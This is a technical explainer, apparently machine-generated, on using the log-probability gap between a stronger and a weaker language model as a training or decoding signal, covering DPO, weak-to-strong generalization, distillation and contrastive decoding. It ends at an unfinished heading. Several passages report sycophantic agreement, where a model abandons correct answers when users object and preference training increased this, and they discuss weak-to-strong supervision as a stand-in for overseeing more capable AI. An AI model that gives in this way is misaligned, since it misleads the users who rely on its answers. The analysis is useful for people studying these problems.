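# Using the gap between strong and weak language models as an alignment training signal

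## What the gap between a strong and a weak model is, and three ways to learn from it

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Two models given the same question will assign different probabilities. If one model is more capable than the other, these differences hold information about what better answers look like. Several training methods use that information as their signal, in place of some or all of the human judgements they would otherwise need. Here, "strong" and "weak" refer only to which model is more capable, not to how well behaved either one is.

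### Tokens, log-probabilities and the stages of training

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the answer has a probability of 0.04. For an answer of several hundred tokens the product is extremely small, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here −3.22, with natural logarithms). To compare two models on the same answer, people subtract the second model's log-probability from the first's. The result is called the log-ratio because it equals the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's. A log-ratio of zero means that both models give the answer the same probability, and 1.1 means that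 the first gives it about three times the probability that the second does.

Training starts with pretraining on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text well but does not readily follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts all later training as post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, follows a common order of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training, and then reinforcement learning. SFT trains the model to imitate given answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It usually also uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model after SFT, to keep the trained model from changing too much from that copy.

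Two models can differ because one has more parameters and more pretraining (a size gap), or because one was made from the other by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (a post-training gap). The two gaps seem to capture different improvements. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) took the difference in log-probabilities between a small chat model and its base model and added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. Mixing scales this way made it possible to separate the two effects, and the experiments found that more pretraining improved factual knowledge while fine-tuning at a larger scale improved adherence to the task.

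### How a log-ratio becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of preference training, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. The training objective trades reward against distance from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

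Here x is the prompt, y is an answer that the model π produces, and r is the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π produces. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem, which takes a few lines to reach. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they merge into one average, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average of

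log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values need not add up to one. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it. What remains is the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible model is

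π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of the answer's reward over β, and rescale. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is impractical because it requires summing over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between them. The remaining part, β times the log-ratio of the trained model to its reference, is the implicit reward.

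Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this to work. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person picks answer y_w over answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Substitute the implicit reward, let the two Z(x) terms cancel, and the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

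Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward is still higher for the rejected answer.

In this example, the chosen answer is the three-token answer from above, which has a probability of 0.04 under the reference model. After some training, its tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so the answer has a probability of 0.12. The log-ratio is log 3, or 1.10, and most of that (0.69) comes from the middle token, whose probability doubled. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward is 0.110. If the rejected answer's probability fell from 0.06 to 0.03 over the same training, its implicit reward is −0.069. The rewards differ by 0.179, which the logistic function converts to a preference probability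 of 0.545, so the loss is 0.608. The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, when the model and its reference were identical.

That is a small improvement, given that one probability tripled and the other halved. To reach a preference probability of 0.9 at this β, the chosen answer's probability would have to rise relative to the rejected one's by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Long answers can reach this factor fairly easily through small changes to each token's probability. If a chosen answer of 200 tokens supplied the whole shift, each token's probability would need to rise by only about 12 percent on average.

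The algebra doesn't require that one model was trained from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any two models define an implicit reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. This is why the log-ratio of a strong and a weak model can be used as a training signal. It should be used with care, though, because nobody chose the reward implied by a size gap, whereas somebody at least chose the reward pursued in post-training.

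The result is exact only for a model that has reached the optimum of the objective, and real training stops short of that. It also assumes that the model writes all of the text after the prompt. An agent that calls tools or talks with a user gets replies from outside, which add terms to the equation for the value of the likely replies. These terms can't be calculated from the two models. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for such agents the log-ratio still gives the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the model would do on average at that point.

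How well an implicit reward generalises depends on how the test answers differ from the training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit reward models and ordinary ones, which have a separate scoring layer, on the same preference data. The implicit models tended to be less accurate than the ordinary ones when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, because they depend more on the particular tokens. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, they did about as well or better. In another experiment, an implicit reward model separated valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes through a network that visit every point once) with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, but could not generate a single valid one. A log-ratio can therefore distinguish good answers from bad ones even when the model cannot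 write a good answer itself.

### Three uses of the gap

The most direct way to use the gap is to score text with the log-ratio itself. This means running both models over the same text, subtracting the weak model's log-probabilities from the strong model's, and treating the result as a measure of quality for a whole answer or for each token. *From r to Q* (2024) provides the theory for scoring individual tokens. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that generates text by choosing tokens that are much likelier under a large "expert" model than under a small "amateur" one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) shows that this method's score has the same form as the implicit reward. Oh and colleagues apply the log-ratio to pairs of checkpoints that developers have already released, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, to score each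 step of an agent's work without any annotation. All of these uses need token probabilities from both models, which rules out models available only through services that return text alone. Token-by-token comparison is also easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

The next method needs only the models' outputs. The strong and weak models answer the same prompts, each strong-model answer is marked as chosen and each weak-model answer as rejected, and DPO is run on the pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) named this kind of training delta learning in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They used model size instead of a judge to decide which answer was better. The recipe they simplified had used GPT-4o to score the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000.

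Pairs of answers and log-ratios are closely related signals. If you had to guess which of two answers came from the strong model, Bayes' rule says the best guess would depend only on the difference between the answers' log-ratios of strong to weak, and it would have the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. Hence Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, observe that when one model wrote all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the two models. A student trained on the pairs learns this reward indirectly, through samples. With this reward in the closed-form solution above and β at 0.1, the ideal student is its reference model multiplied by the tenth power of the strong-to-weak ratio. Limited data and short training keep real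 students far from that ideal, but the method still pushes them to exaggerate whatever separates the two models.

A weak model can instead teach a strong one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on true labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Their students consistently outperformed the teacher. They suggest that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to bring out an ability it already has. To measure how well the labels do this, one also trains the same large model on true labels and treats its performance as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers. Training the student itself requires only the weak model's labels. The method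 uses the gap between the two models by drawing on what the student learned in pretraining that the teacher could not have taught it.

### What stands in for human judgement, and what comes with it

Ordinary preference training works as far as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. Ranking two models by strength might help here because nobody has to read the answers to establish the ranking, which comes from parameter counts or from scores on tests that people can mark. If the stronger model's answers are also better on questions that nobody can mark, pairs and log-ratios provide a usable signal where human ratings fail. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, which is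 hard to check on the very questions where it matters.

Weak labels also bear on this problem because the weak model stands in for the human and the strong student for a system more capable than its overseers. Researchers can run this experiment today and check the results against true labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept the analogy in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they had AI agents search for better methods. Burns and colleagues note that the analogy is imperfect. Future models will probably know very well how humans err, which would make it easier for a student to copy its overseer's mistakes than when the overseer is a small network. Current models also saw human-level work in pretraining, whereas superhuman ability may be harder to elicit. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 post, responds to the complaint that this work is capability research under another name.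 It argues that the method matters most where accurate labels are missing, as they are for human values, though solving weak-to-strong generalization would not necessarily solve alignment.

The complaint applies with more force to the log-ratio and to pairs, because both rank by capability. A model that is better at mathematics may or may not be more honest or more willing to accept correction, and training on the gap will pass on any difference between the two models that shows in their text. To see what such a difference can contain, Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, two models of similar size from different developers, on a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. By a weighted version of the log-ratio, the word Llama most favoured relative to Gemma was "Freedom". "Love" came second from the bottom, above only a piece of formatting. "Freedom" ranked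 above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families. Using the gap between these models as a reward would therefore reward a preference among values that no one chose to include.

A more worrying case comes from an actual training pipeline. Blank and colleagues tested how often OLMo-3-7B gives up a correct answer because the user objects, a failure they call sycophantic agreement. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after preference training. In nearly half of the preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, but the larger model is worse on this behaviour, giving in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that language-model judges and probes of internal activity found hardly any sycophancy in the pairs themselves, so reading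 the data would not have revealed the problem. Anyone who builds a signal from two models therefore has to check, for each behaviour, how the strong model differs from the weak one and how much of that difference the student learns.

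## Choosing which two models to compare

Subtracting one model's log-probabilities from another's cancels whatever the two models share. A student can only learn from what is left, so the choice of pair fixes what the signal can contain. Developers mostly use four kinds of pair:

- A large and a small model from one family, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. These are free, because developers already release models in several sizes, and the difference is mostly a size gap.
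- One model before and after post-training, which leaves only the post-training gap.
- An earlier and a later checkpoint from one training run. This isolates a stretch of training, for example the preference stage alone.
- A large post-trained model and a small base model. People often end up with this pair by default, because they have a strong teacher and a small student, and the student's starting checkpoint is the obvious reference. It mixes a size gap with a post-training gap.

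### Splitting a mixed gap into its parts

In the mixed pair, call the large post-trained model the teacher and the small one the student base. Putting the teacher's own base model in the middle separates the two gaps:

log(teacher / student base) = log(teacher / teacher base) + log(teacher base / student base)

The post-training gap is the ratio of the teacher's probability to the teacher base's, and the size gap is the ratio of the teacher base's probability to the student base's. For any token or answer, multiplying the two gives the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student base's, because the teacher base's probability cancels.

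Suppose a token has probability 0.30 under the teacher, 0.10 under the teacher base and 0.02 under the student base. The mixed reward is ln(0.30/0.02) = 2.71. Post-training contributes ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 and size contributes ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, so most of the reward reflects size, even if the developer thinks of it as a reward for what post-training taught.

The two gaps can also have opposite signs. Suppose a token's probability is 0.10 under the post-trained teacher, 0.20 under the large base model and 0.05 under the small one. Post-training halved the token's probability (−0.69), but the large base model gives it four times the probability that the small one does (+1.39). The mixed reward is +0.69, so the student learns to favour a token that post-training made the teacher use less.

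The shares attributed to size and post-training depend on which model goes in the middle. The algebra works equally well with a post-trained version of the small model. If that model gave the token in the first example a probability of 0.05, the size gap would be ln 6 = 1.79 and the post-training gap ln 2.5 = 0.92. The total would still be 2.71, but size would account for 66% of it instead of 59%. There is no single correct split, because post-training can affect a large and a small model differently. The teacher's base model is the natural choice if the aim is to pass on the effects of the teacher's own post-training.

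### Removing the size gap from the reward

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tested whether taking out the size gap helps. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The usual reward for a token is log(teacher / student). This equals log(teacher / reference) − log(student / reference), whatever the reference is, so in ordinary distillation the reference makes no difference. It starts to matter once the developer gives the teacher's part a weight other than one. Yang and colleagues used 1.25 (a technique they call reward extrapolation), which makes the reward

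log(teacher / student) + 0.25 · log(teacher / reference)

The default reference model was the student's base. "Reward correction" uses the teacher's base instead, so the added reward no longer includes the size gap between teacher and student. For the token with probability 0.30 under the teacher, 0.10 under the teacher's base and 0.02 under the student's base, this lowers the added reward from 0.68 to 0.27.

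The experiment used two teachers, one copy of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and another trained the same way on code. Each taught Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen3-1.7B or the original Qwen3-4B as the reference. Before this training, the student averaged 8.8% on four mathematics competitions, while the original 4B model scored 15.4% and the mathematics teacher 46.0%. Reinforcement learning accounts for 30.6 of the 37.2 points between student and teacher, and size for only 6.6. Reward correction, which uses the original 4B model as the reference, gave better average results than the default 1.7B reference, both in mathematics and on three code benchmarks.

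This is decent evidence that the correction can help, but it comes from one model family and one pair of sizes. The swap also changes the strength of the added reward, not just its content, and in the worked example it cuts that reward by more than half. Yang and colleagues found elsewhere that raising the weight from 1.25 to 1.5 could destabilise training and lower scores, so some of the benefit might come from the reward being weaker. Keeping the student's base as the reference and lowering the weight would be a useful control.

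The correction also takes more compute. A second model of the teacher's size has to score every token the student writes, in addition to the teacher, whereas the default needs only a second model of the student's size. The extra compute matters much less when the two models being compared are smaller than the model they guide. The method in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* needs one pass through the large model and two through small ones for each token, so its total compute approaches that of the large model alone as the size difference grows.

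Later papers use different reference models. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) keeps the student's initial checkpoint, while *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) uses the teacher's base model. Both call the method ExOPD, so readers can't tell from the name which gap the reward contains.

### What different pairs taught the same student

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, trained the same student with different pairs of models. The student, Qwen3-8B, averaged 18.4% on eight sets of competition mathematics problems. Its reward was the log-ratio of the pair's probabilities, and a separate penalty kept it near its starting point, so neither model in the pair had to be related to the student. The figures below are in percentage points.

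| Stronger model / reference | What separates them | Score gap within the pair | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after / before RL | reinforcement learning (RL) | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B after / before RL | RL | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after / before SFT | SFT | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, middle / early checkpoint | part of an RL run | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, late / middle checkpoint | part of an RL run | 5.4 | 25.0 |
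| Qwen3-4B after RL / Qwen3-1.7B | RL and size | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-1.7B | size | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-4B | size | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B / Qwen2.5-7B | mainly model generation | 16.6 | 8.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that differences from task-specific training transfer consistently, while differences from scale alone transfer weakly or not at all. The claim about scale seems too strong. Some of the scale pairs had almost nothing to transfer. Qwen3-8B scored only 0.6 points above Qwen3-4B, and in that pair the stronger model was the student itself. Another pair they class as scale, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had nearly the same gap as the 1.7B model before and after RL, and it produced nearly the same gain.

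Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, found a clearer benefit from comparing models of different sizes. They added the difference between the predictions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B to those of Qwen3-8B, then trained the 8B model towards the result. Its average score over four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although both models in the pair were weaker than it was. This gain was a bit under half of the 13.2-point gap between the pair. When the pair was instead a 4B model before and after RL, the gap was 33.9 points and the 8B model gained 34.8. A size gap can evidently provide a useful training signal, but it seems to be less efficient than a gap produced by RL.

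Mixed pairs did surprisingly well. The student scored only one point lower with Qwen3-1.7B as the reference for the RL-trained 4B model than with the 4B model's own starting checkpoint. With Qwen2.5-3B as the reference, the student gained 29.1 points, more than with the matched checkpoint. This is evidence against the idea that a size gap adds only noise to the reward. But Wu and colleagues measured only mathematics and code, so their results don't show whether the wider gap also passed on unwanted behaviour.

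The checkpoint pairs show that test scores are a poor guide to how much a student will learn from a pair. The 4B model improved by about the same amount over two stretches of the same RL run, but the pair from one stretch raised the student's score by 9.6 points and the pair from the other raised it by 25.0. In the more useful pair, the two models' 16 most likely tokens overlapped by 87% on average, compared with 92% in the other pair, so the student had more of a difference to learn from.

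The benefit of comparing the teacher with its own pre-training or pre-RL checkpoint may depend on whether the teacher is larger or smaller than the student. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared plain distillation with a reward equal to the teacher's log-ratio to its own pre-RL checkpoint, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. The log-ratio reward did better mainly when the teacher was smaller than the student. This is plausible because imitating a small teacher also copies its limitations, and subtracting the earlier checkpoint's log-probabilities removes many of them. Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, where subtracting the teacher's base consistently beat ordinary distillation in mathematics, science and code.

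### Vocabulary, family and missing checkpoints

A token-level log-ratio compares two models' probabilities for the same token. If one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and the other splits it into three, their log-probabilities can't be subtracted without an extra method of matching the tokens. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) studies a stricter case, in which the teacher, its base and the student share an architecture, a tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) and an origin. The shared origin makes the difference between teacher and base easy to interpret as what RL changed in that context.

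Even when the subtraction works, the student may not benefit. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the RL gap from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26.8 points but changed the scores of three Qwen2.5 students by between −1.7 and +1.4 points. When they replaced the Qwen3-4B reference with Qwen2.5-3B, the same three students gained between 2.3 and 6.7 points, though all still scored below 10%. By the identity above, the two rewards differ by exactly log(Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-3B). Reward correction removes this sort of difference, but keeping it helped here. In the other direction, a pair descended from Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B over Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 24.6 points. A builder should therefore test a pair on the actual student before relying on results from another student.

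The biggest obstacle is often that the earlier checkpoint isn't public. Yang and colleagues wanted to correct the reward from a 30B teacher but could not get its pre-RL version, so they used a 4B teacher instead. Released models can also differ in more than one way. Yu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models by size, but those models had already gone through post-training, and Qwen's developers trained some of their smaller models by distillation from larger ones, so the difference between two such models is not purely one of size. Families such as Olmo 3, which have public checkpoints from several training stages, allow much cleaner comparisons.

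When the signal is passed on as text, the student doesn't need to share a vocabulary or model family with the pair being compared, but the two models in the pair still need to share both with each other. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated answers from tokens that a post-trained model favoured much more than its pretrained checkpoint did, then trained other models on those answers. They tried nine combinations of teacher and student from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, students trained on these answers outperformed students trained on the teacher's ordinary answers in all nine combinations. In eight, they also outperformed students trained on the best of five ordinary answers. The teachers still had to be models whose pretrained and post-trained versions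 were both public.

### Is one gap values and the other capability?

Post-training gaps and size gaps seem to separate values from capability only partly. If the separation were clean, someone could transfer good behaviour without making a model more capable just by picking the right pair. Ichinose and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they describe their subtraction as suppressing pretrained knowledge and keeping instruction-following. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning* gives it some support. Combining a large base model with the changes from small-scale fine-tuning captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model had over a small one. But the combination also made answers somewhat more helpful, so the split was not clean. GPT-4 scored both qualities, and in a separate check it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained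 any factual error, though GPT-4 was usually right when they disagreed.

The gap between a model before and after post-training carries capability when the post-training was for capability. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5B model before and after RL on mathematics and used the log-ratio between the two versions to train a 7B model. The 7B model's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, although the small model scored only 51.3% even after RL. Training the 7B model to imitate the small model directly lowered its score to about 50%. RL may partly just bring out abilities that pretraining had already put there, but the student still becomes better at mathematics, which is what matters to someone hoping to transfer values alone.

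A teacher can also improve its student without passing on knowledge of the answers. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a post-trained teacher improved its student even when the training set held only problems the teacher got wrong. A teacher trained with the student's own recipe didn't help, even on problems it always solved. What the student learned from the post-trained teacher is hard to classify as either "values" or "capability".

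The gap between a model before and after post-training also includes more than the values developers intended. During preference training, OLMo-3-7B became much more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, so a training signal from comparing the checkpoints before and after that stage would probably reward giving in.

The claim that size gaps carry only capability is also wrong, although the evidence is less direct. Christian and colleagues traced differences in reward models' values back to pretraining, which is part of what a size gap contains, though two sizes within one family may differ less than Gemma and Llama did. Qwen3-32B gives in to users far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, but both are post-trained, so that comparison alone doesn't show which gap is responsible. Yu and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens also found considerable overlap between the two gaps. Planning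 made up 8.6% of all tokens in the solutions they studied, compared with 15.7% of the top 1% of tokens rewarded by the RL pair and 12.6% of the top 1% rewarded by the size pair.

Before training, a developer can use the identity to check whether the mixed reward contains a push towards a particular behaviour. To test for sycophancy, the developer compares two answers to the same prompt, one that keeps to a correct claim and one that drops it when the user objects, and calculates the post-training and size gaps for each. If the size gap is larger for the answer that gives in, the mixed reward contains a push towards sycophancy that does not come from the teacher's post-training. The models only need to score fixed text, so the check works even for base models that would not reliably answer the question themselves.

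## Scoring and steering text by comparing two models

Developers can use the gap between two models without training another model on it. Subtracting a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's gives scores that can change which tokens the strong model picks as it writes, or rank existing answers. The difference between a small model before and after alignment training can also steer a much larger model without changing its weights. Because the gap directly affects the output in these uses, developers can see what a pair would teach a student before training one, with fairly little compute.

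### Contrastive decoding, one token at a time

A language model's most probable text is often poor. When Li and colleagues had OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, always pick its most probable next token, it repeated itself almost constantly. Sampling tokens at random avoids the repetition, but the text tends to drift off topic. Smaller models have these faults to a greater degree, so contrastive decoding uses a small amateur to find and avoid them in a large expert. For each new token, the method works like this:

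1. Take the probability of the expert's most probable token and multiply it by α, a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues used 0.1.
2. Discard every token whose probability under the expert is below that threshold. This filter is the plausibility mask.
3. For each remaining token, subtract the amateur's log-probability from the expert's.
4. Choose the token with the highest result. (Li and colleagues kept the five best partial texts at each step instead of only one, which is called beam search.)

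Suppose three candidate tokens have the probabilities below, and thousands of other tokens share what is left.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Log-ratio | Passes the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.18 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.79 | yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 | 3.00 | no |

The threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Token C has the highest ratio, but the mask removes it because the expert gives it a probability of only 0.01. The method then picks B, whereas the expert alone would have picked A.

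The mask is necessary because log-ratios are unreliable for very improbable tokens. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the expert gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it so much less that it had the highest log-ratio of any token (10.6). Easy tokens have the opposite problem. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio is close to zero. The mask solves this too, because no other token reaches the threshold when the expert gives "orn" such a high probability. Removing the mask lowered the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human text, from 0.92 to 0.01.

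O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the mask but changed the score to

(1 + β) · log(expert) − β · log(amateur)

This is equivalent to multiplying the expert's probability by the expert-to-amateur ratio raised to the power β. The expert's own probability now counts for much more. With β at 0.5, token A scores 0.5 × 0.83^0.5 = 0.46 and B scores 0.3 × 6^0.5 = 0.73, so B still wins. With β below about 0.26, A would win instead. Even without a mask, C would overtake B only with β above 2.8, which fits O'Brien and Lewis's observation that α makes little difference when β is below 1. As β grows, the method approaches the original one.

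The new score has the same form as the closed-form solution in preference training, applied one token at a time, with the expert as the reference model and the log-ratio as the reward. However, a larger β here moves the output further from the reference, while in preference training it keeps the output closer.

### Where it helps and where it doesn't

Li and colleagues used OPT-13B as the expert and OPT-125M as the amateur to continue news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories. They compared the results with nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most probable tokens. Contrastive decoding scored slightly higher on MAUVE (0.91 against 0.89 on Wikipedia, for example), and its bigger gain was in staying on topic. Human raters judged contrastive decoding more coherent in 56% of comparisons on Wikipedia prompts, and nucleus sampling in 24%. The two were nearly level on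 fluency, at 42% and 38%.

The method lowered scores on summarization when a small summarization model was the amateur. Li and colleagues argue that both models' most probable summaries are already good, so the subtraction mostly removes desirable qualities.

O'Brien and Lewis then tried reasoning problems, with LLaMA-65B as the expert and a 1.5B model trained on the same data as the amateur. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.7% with β at 0.25. With β at 1 it fell to 44.6%, well below the expert alone. The results with β at 0.5 show how uneven the benefit was:

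| Test | What it asks for | Expert alone (%) | With contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv | arithmetic word problems | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP | arithmetic word problems | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH | harder mathematics | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| StrategyQA | commonsense reasoning in several steps | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 77.5 | 77.1 |
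| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| OpenBookQA | recall of science facts | 60.0 | 57.8 |

O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies what the expert has learned better than the amateur, and that on MATH the expert had too little skill to amplify. The same reasoning would explain why the method gave no consistent gain on GSM8K when the model had to answer without writing out its steps. The drop in factual recall is harder to explain this way, because more pretraining also improves factual knowledge.

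O'Brien and Lewis also read 100 GSM8K answers by hand to see how contrastive decoding changed the mistakes. Arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. They conclude that contrastive decoding is worse at arithmetic but better at logical reasoning. Differences this small could easily be chance, although a separate test on bare sums also found a slight drop (58.4% to 57.6%). There is better evidence that answers copied less text from the question, because that finding came from a comparison of 26,000 samples. These results are all from untuned 2023 models that got half of these problems wrong, so the gains may not carry over to current models.

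### Choosing the amateur, and paying for it

A good amateur makes the same mistakes as the expert, but more often. Smaller amateurs therefore usually work better, up to a point. With LLaMA-65B as the expert, a 1.5B amateur improved reasoning and a 7B amateur made it worse, presumably because the 7B model shares too many of the expert's strengths. At the other extreme, Li and colleagues got a MAUVE score of only 0.73 with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model makes so many unrelated errors that subtracting its predictions does little to remove the expert's faults. O'Brien and Lewis found that stopping the amateur's training early also helped.

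The amateur can even be the expert itself with part of its input removed. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. One of their best amateurs was the same model without the recording. Using it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one benchmark from 69.6% to 82.7%, but DeSTA2.5-Audio gained only 1.1 points there, and Audio Flamingo 3 got slightly worse on another benchmark.

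The three models made different kinds of mistakes, which seems to explain most of this. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each wrong answer into one of four groups, then checked how many answers in each group became correct. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni average the results from two amateurs, one that heard nothing and one that heard a noisy recording:

- false claims that there was no recording: 41%
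- guesses and refusals: 34%
- wrong answers backed by specific evidence: 23%
- wrong answers asserted without evidence: 19%

Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were bare assertions, and four fifths of DeSTA2.5-Audio's came with specific evidence, so neither model made many of the errors that contrastive decoding corrects most often. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the amateur's predictions were full of words like "Hmm" and "Sorry", so subtracting those predictions mainly suppressed hesitation.

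Using a smaller model as the amateur may well correct different errors than using a model deprived of its input. With either kind of amateur, the subtraction cancels whatever the expert and amateur share, so the method is poorly suited to correcting falsehoods that both models state confidently. The subtraction might also remove justified hesitation, so anyone who wants a model to admit uncertainty should check for this.

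*Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) uses several amateurs because a single one shows only some of the possible faults. One version averages the penalties from all the amateurs, and another applies a penalty only where most of them agree. Developers can choose what to subtract by including amateurs with a particular fault, such as toxic language or an overly informal tone. Sen and colleagues report better fluency, coherence and diversity than with a single amateur, but each extra amateur must also be run for every token.

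O'Brien and Lewis estimate that a 1.5B amateur adds only 3.25% to the computation of running a 65B expert. The overhead is larger when the models are closer in size, and comparing a post-trained model with its base roughly doubles the computation. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recovers much of the lost speed by adding a small model that drafts several tokens at a time. The expert and the amateur then check the whole draft in parallel and reject tokens where necessary, so the final text follows the same probabilities as ordinary contrastive decoding. With 8B experts, average speed rose by a factor of 1.65 to 1.95.

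The drafting model approximates only the expert, which works because the expert and amateur usually assign similar probabilities. At 81% of positions, their probabilities for the chosen token differed by a factor of less than 2.7. Most of the contrast therefore comes from a minority of tokens. This becomes a problem when the same subtraction is used to score a whole answer.

### Scoring answers that already exist

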